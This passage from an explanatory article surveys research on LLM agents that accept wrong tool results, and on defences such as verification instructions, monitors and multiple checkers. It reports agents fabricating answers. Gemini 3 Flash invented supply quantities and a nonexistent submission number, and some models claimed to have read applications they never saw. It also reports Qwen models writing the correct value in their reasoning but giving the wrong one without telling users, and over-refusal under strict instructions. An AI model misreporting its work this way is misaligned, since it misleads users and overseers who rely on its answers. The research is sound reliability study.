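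The models were less likely to adopt the executor's wrong results when the errors were easy to spot. They adopted 56% of wrong results with the correct sign but 15% of those with the sign reversed, and 57% of wrong logarithms but 13% of wrong additions.

A high adoption rate does not mean that the models should trust tools less, because a model that always preferred its own memory would gain nothing from search. Six of the models answered 53% of the search questions correctly on their own and 94% with correct search results. Even if every corrupted search led to a wrong answer, search would have to be wrong on about 44% of questions before these models did better without it. On the sums, the same models scored 86% alone and nearly 100% with a correct executor, so an executor that was wrong 14% of the time could cancel the benefit. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents did better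 with reliable tools than with no feedback, but worse than with no feedback when the tools kept misleading them.

Errors from two tools compound much as the chain formula predicts. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required finding a literary fact, looking up a number for it in a table and doing a calculation. When both tools returned wrong results, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 19.8% with search and code, and from 98.8% to 26.2% with a sub-agent and code. With search and code, the models adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts and 52.7% of the wrong calculations. If the two errors were independent, about 18% of runs (0.374 × 0.473) would escape both, close to the observed 19.8%.

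Sometimes the planner has little information with which to check a result. In a test on long documents, the models received a sub-agent's report but not the document, and they adopted the report's false claim 94.7% of the time. Without the report, they had answered only 40% of these four-option questions correctly.

Stronger models resisted wrong results somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong value 49% to 59% of the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. These override rates are imprecise because each model tried each question only once with the tool and once without. For Claude Sonnet 5, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

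### The right value in the reasoning, the wrong one in the answer

A planner may notice a problem with a result and still pass it on. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote before their final answers in runs where they adopted the wrong result. Two Qwen models make their full reasoning available. When the wrong result came from the code executor, the smaller model mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and the larger one in 96%. They wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64% of the runs, respectively. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so in 12 of 173 runs.

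The figures for GPT and Gemini models are less informative, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning and many runs don't have even a summary. The mentions of a conflict that were counted also include doubts about rounding or formatting. But the Qwen results show that a model can notice a conflict and still report the wrong number. Across all models and corruptions in search and code, only 4.2% of answers that used a wrong result included a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

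In arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2% of the executor's wrong numbers, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same wrong numbers in the question. The models were told to use the tool in the first case and to solve the problem themselves in the second, so the higher rate may partly reflect the models following that instruction rather than treating the number as correct. In web search, the models adopted wrong values about as often from the user as from the tool.

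Similarly, in one experiment, a single false detector message led a model to deny that a plainly visible object was there.

### Errors with a message and errors without one

Whereas Yang and colleagues measured where the wrong value ended up, Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether the agent noticed it. Six models from three families ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks in simulated systems for travel booking, trading, file management and other uses. Most trials had one fault, after which the tools worked normally. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. In the fourth kind, the tool returned a wrong result without an error message, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

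Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the call, the result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 91.3% |

The three faults with error messages had nearly identical detection rates, although they require different responses. The 26.8% false-alarm rate on correct results (first row) suggests that the 58.8% detection rate for silent errors overstates how well agents recognise wrong values. If an agent recognises a fraction d of wrong values and flags the rest as often as it flags correct results, then d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588, so d is about 0.44.

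Half of the trials used reasoning models, each with a sibling from the same family that answers without long reasoning. The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 points less often than their siblings but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered no better. But the judging model had access only to the agent's reply, so a fault that the agent noticed but did not mention counted as missed. The Qwen models in the other study often noticed errors without mentioning them.

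In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, introduced nine kinds of fault, and examined the final answers. Of 2,100 runs with a fault, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure, such as a report that the data were unavailable, and 17.3% in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact.

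How runs ended depended heavily on the kind of fault. When the system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. In one case, a shop's revenue was $48,750, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added these up correctly and reported the result, $32,000, as the total for all rows.

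Agents seldom retried a tool that returned partial or malformed data. In 91% of runs with such data, the agent repeated the call at most once. When Kaynar and colleagues replaced misleading partial results with empty ones, correct answers rose from 42.0% to 55.6%. A module that cannot return complete results should therefore return an error.

In this study, removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised the share of wrong answers stated as fact by 8.3 points. This does not contradict Kraishan's result, which came from comparing different models rather than the same agents with and without reasoning.

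A module can also report a failure when it has succeeded. If a booking service times out after making the booking, an agent that retries will book twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a program that first checks whether the action has taken effect and retries only if it has not.

### Does it help to ask for a check?

The two studies of wrong results seem to disagree about whether instructions help. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions, which told the model to compare the result with what it already knew, to run a different kind of check if the two conflicted, and to report conflicts to the user. The table gives the share of wrong results that six models adopted, followed by their accuracy when the tool was correct.

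| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4%, accuracy 94.2% | 39.0%, accuracy 68.1% | 40.2%, accuracy 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6%, accuracy 90.9% | 29.3%, accuracy 63.7% | 31.2%, accuracy 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0%, accuracy 94.2% | 35.2%, accuracy 69.9% | 30.4%, accuracy 99.9% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0%, accuracy 93.3% | 38.0%, accuracy 66.4% | 38.6%, accuracy 99.9% |

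Asking the models to verify results reduced their adoption of wrong ones with all three tools, without lowering accuracy. Asking for a comparison reduced it more for search and summaries, but also made the models less likely to accept correct results. With the comparison instruction, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%.

Kraishan told Claude Haiku 4.5, both with and without long reasoning, to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. This barely changed how often the model detected errors. For silent errors, the detection rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

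Yang and colleagues counted wrong values in final answers, while Kraishan's detection rate counts only whether the model noticed a problem. Yang's models often noticed a conflict before adopting the wrong value, so a verification instruction could change what a model does about a conflict without making it notice more of them. The line Kraishan added did not change recovery either, but recovery is measured from the final state of the simulated system, which stays the same when an agent merely reports a wrong value. The instructions also differ. One tells the model what to do if there is a conflict, and the other asks for a general check after every call.

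Kraishan's test was also too small to rule out an effect of the size that Yang and colleagues found. Only 96 trials with the added line and 96 without it involved a silent error. If the trials are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, which is larger than the 4 to 10 points by which verification reduced adoption. The choice of model could explain the rest of the difference between the two studies. With the code executor, the same instruction reduced adoption by 29 points in GPT-5.4-nano and had no effect on Gemma-4-31B. An earlier study that Kraishan cites found that a short warning did help models spot silent errors, but those models were judging a single output on request, not carrying out a longer task.

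Yang and colleagues' design made verification unusually hard, because a follow-up search returned the same wrong value and a repeated request to the sub-agent returned the same text. The models could reject a wrong result only by relying on their own knowledge or reasoning, so the instruction might help more where a second source is available. The code executor's errors were easier to detect, because it multiplied every number it printed by the same factor. With a factor of 1.5, a model that used it to compute 2 + 2 would have received 6.

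### Missing modules and unsuitable substitutes

When the module a task requires is missing or broken, the planner may use another one instead. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated systems. In each pair, one version can be done and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent passes the pair only if it does the first and either refuses the second or asks for clarification, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

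On average, the 17 models passed 67% of pairs in which the change was a missing tool, and 56% of those in which a necessary tool kept failing and had no substitute. They passed only 28% when the evidence conflicted, for example when the user said a meeting was at 2 pm and the calendar showed 3 pm.

In a task about sending relief supplies after a disaster, the instructions required a check that the supplies were available, but the tool for this was missing. Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls, invented quantities such as 1,200 bottles of water, and reported a submission number that did not exist. In a task about student financial aid, the tool for reading applications was missing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used a different tool and reported their conclusions as if they had read the application. Gemini wrote that there was no sign of a payment schedule, but the substitute tool returned no information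 about schedules. In a third case, a model correctly told the user that the required word counter was missing, then carried out the remaining steps anyway.

A working tool can also be unsuitable as a check. In one task, the agent had to confirm health data in which a user's location changed by about 7 kilometres within 10 minutes, too far to walk. Some models called a verification tool that compared only the times of the records, and took a pass as proof that all the data was consistent. Others suggested that the user was travelling, a reasonable guess since a car could cover the distance at 42 kilometres an hour. None of the models told the user that the jump was unexplained.

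Like the Qwen models in their reasoning, the agents often failed even after seeing the evidence. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's result, 74% of failures came after the agent had received that result.

### What the defences cost

Ordinary code can check a value before the planner receives it. For the restaurant bill, it could require a stated unit and accept only exchange rates between 20 and 30 koruna to the euro. This would stop the Swedish rate of 11 and the inverted rate of 0.04, but a wrong rate of 27 would pass and change the friend's share from €20.24 to €18.74. In Yang and colleagues' main corruption of the code executor, half of the errors were no larger than about 10%, apart from the sign. Setting a range narrow enough to catch these would require knowing the answer in advance.

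Fixed rules work better for actions than for unknown values. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined airline tasks in which the tools accepted any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. The paper proposes code that enforces the policy before an action runs, much as Winikoff suggested for cancellations. Someone has to write each rule, and a rule cannot check whether the facts it receives are true.

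Code can also compare the planner's answer with what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that extracts the main values from an answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool's output. If the answer is a total or an average, the monitor recalculates it from the data. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also checks for repeated failed calls and for drift from the original question. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps.

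These code checks catch values that the planner invented, but on their own they do not catch wrong values that the module returned, because they compare the answer with the module's output. The $32,000 revenue figure would pass, since it is the exact sum of the rows that the agent received. Before they turned to code, Kaynar and colleagues had asked a language model whether an answer was invented. Of the model's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

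A planner needs evidence from another source to catch a module's error, though calling the module again helps if the fault was temporary. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), data agents received plausible wrong results, such as a sales figure attached to the wrong store. Retrying worked well when the fault occurred once, but when it recurred, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking. In the sales example, the original table still held the correct figure, so reading it directly would have been a better check than calling the faulty tool again. Checking a second source takes at least one more call, and the planner needs a rule for when the two sources disagree.

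A service can also label its results by reliability. Yang and colleagues attached labels to corrupted search results and told six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted the wrong value in 75.4% of cases with no label, 74.9% with the label "high" and 70.3% with "low". All six adopted fewer wrong values under "low" than under "high", but a five-point drop is small for a warning that the result is unreliable. Without the instruction, the labels made no reliable difference. A service also needs some evidence that a result is doubtful before it can correctly label it "low".

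Training the models worked no better. One method, which taught them to prefer answers that resisted corrupted results, reduced adoption of those results by at most 4.7 points. Training on examples of correct behaviour raised adoption in GPT-OSS-20B by about 10 points or more. A probe of the kind used to predict whether a model needs a tool distinguished corrupted executor results from correct ones almost perfectly, even in runs where the model accepted both. Adjusting the model's activations along the probe's direction lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on corrupted problems from 23% to 29%. A stronger adjustment cut its accuracy with correct results from 100% to 10%.

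The planner's remaining option is to stop and tell the user, which prevents wrong answers but may mean refusing tasks that the agent could do. Liu and colleagues reran their paired tasks with a strict instruction to refuse or ask whenever a request was unclear, a tool was missing or the results conflicted.

| Model | Instruction | Stops when it should | Wrongly refuses or asks | Passes both versions |
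|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 44.0% | 5.4% | 40.1% |
| | Strict | 75.1% | 11.5% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 79.0% | 18.8% | 59.1% |
| | Strict | 92.9% | 40.7% | 51.2% |

The instruction helped Gemini, which had rarely stopped, and hurt Claude, which was already cautious. A developer would therefore need to measure both kinds of mistake for each model before adding the instruction.

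### Checkers that share the planner's mistakes

Adding more checkers is one defence, but how much it helps depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If each checker approves 20% of wrong results and their mistakes are independent, the chain formula implies that three checkers will all approve a wrong result only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

In practice, some errors are harder than others for every checker to spot. Let α be the probability that a checker approves a particular wrong result. If k checkers of the same kind examine that result, they all approve it with probability α^k. The average of this probability over all errors, E[α^k], is larger than (E[α])^k, the figure that the chain formula gives, whenever α varies between errors and k > 1.

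Suppose a fifth of the errors are subtle and have an α of 0.9, while the rest have an α of 0.025. The average is still 20%, but three checkers now all approve 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.025³, or about 14.6%, of the wrong results. That is 18 times the estimate of 0.8%. Nearly all the approved errors are subtle, and a fourth checker would approve most of them too.

A language model can miss errors when it checks another model's answers, and it is more likely to miss its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected wrong answers to medical questions about images from six models, then had the models judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. Even after accounting for how lenient each checker was and how hard each error was to catch, a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself. So a planner that reviews its own work, even in a fresh conversation,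 is a weaker check than its accuracy on other models' errors would suggest. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends testing a checker on errors the planner actually makes, and cites evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to detect.

The same dependence can exist between a planner and a module. If a search engine returns an outdated page and the planner learned the same outdated fact in training, the two will agree. The override rate misses this case because it counts only questions the model answers correctly on its own.

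Combining checkers with different blind spots catches more errors but takes more checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a system in which a single checker approved 76% of the errors in its blind spots. Four checkers with separate blind spots, any of which could reject an answer, reduced this to 40% but required four checks per question. The lowest error rate users could reach fell from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of the answers against a fully reliable source used far fewer resources but lowered that rate only to 22%, because most of these checks fell on answers that the ordinary checker could already judge.
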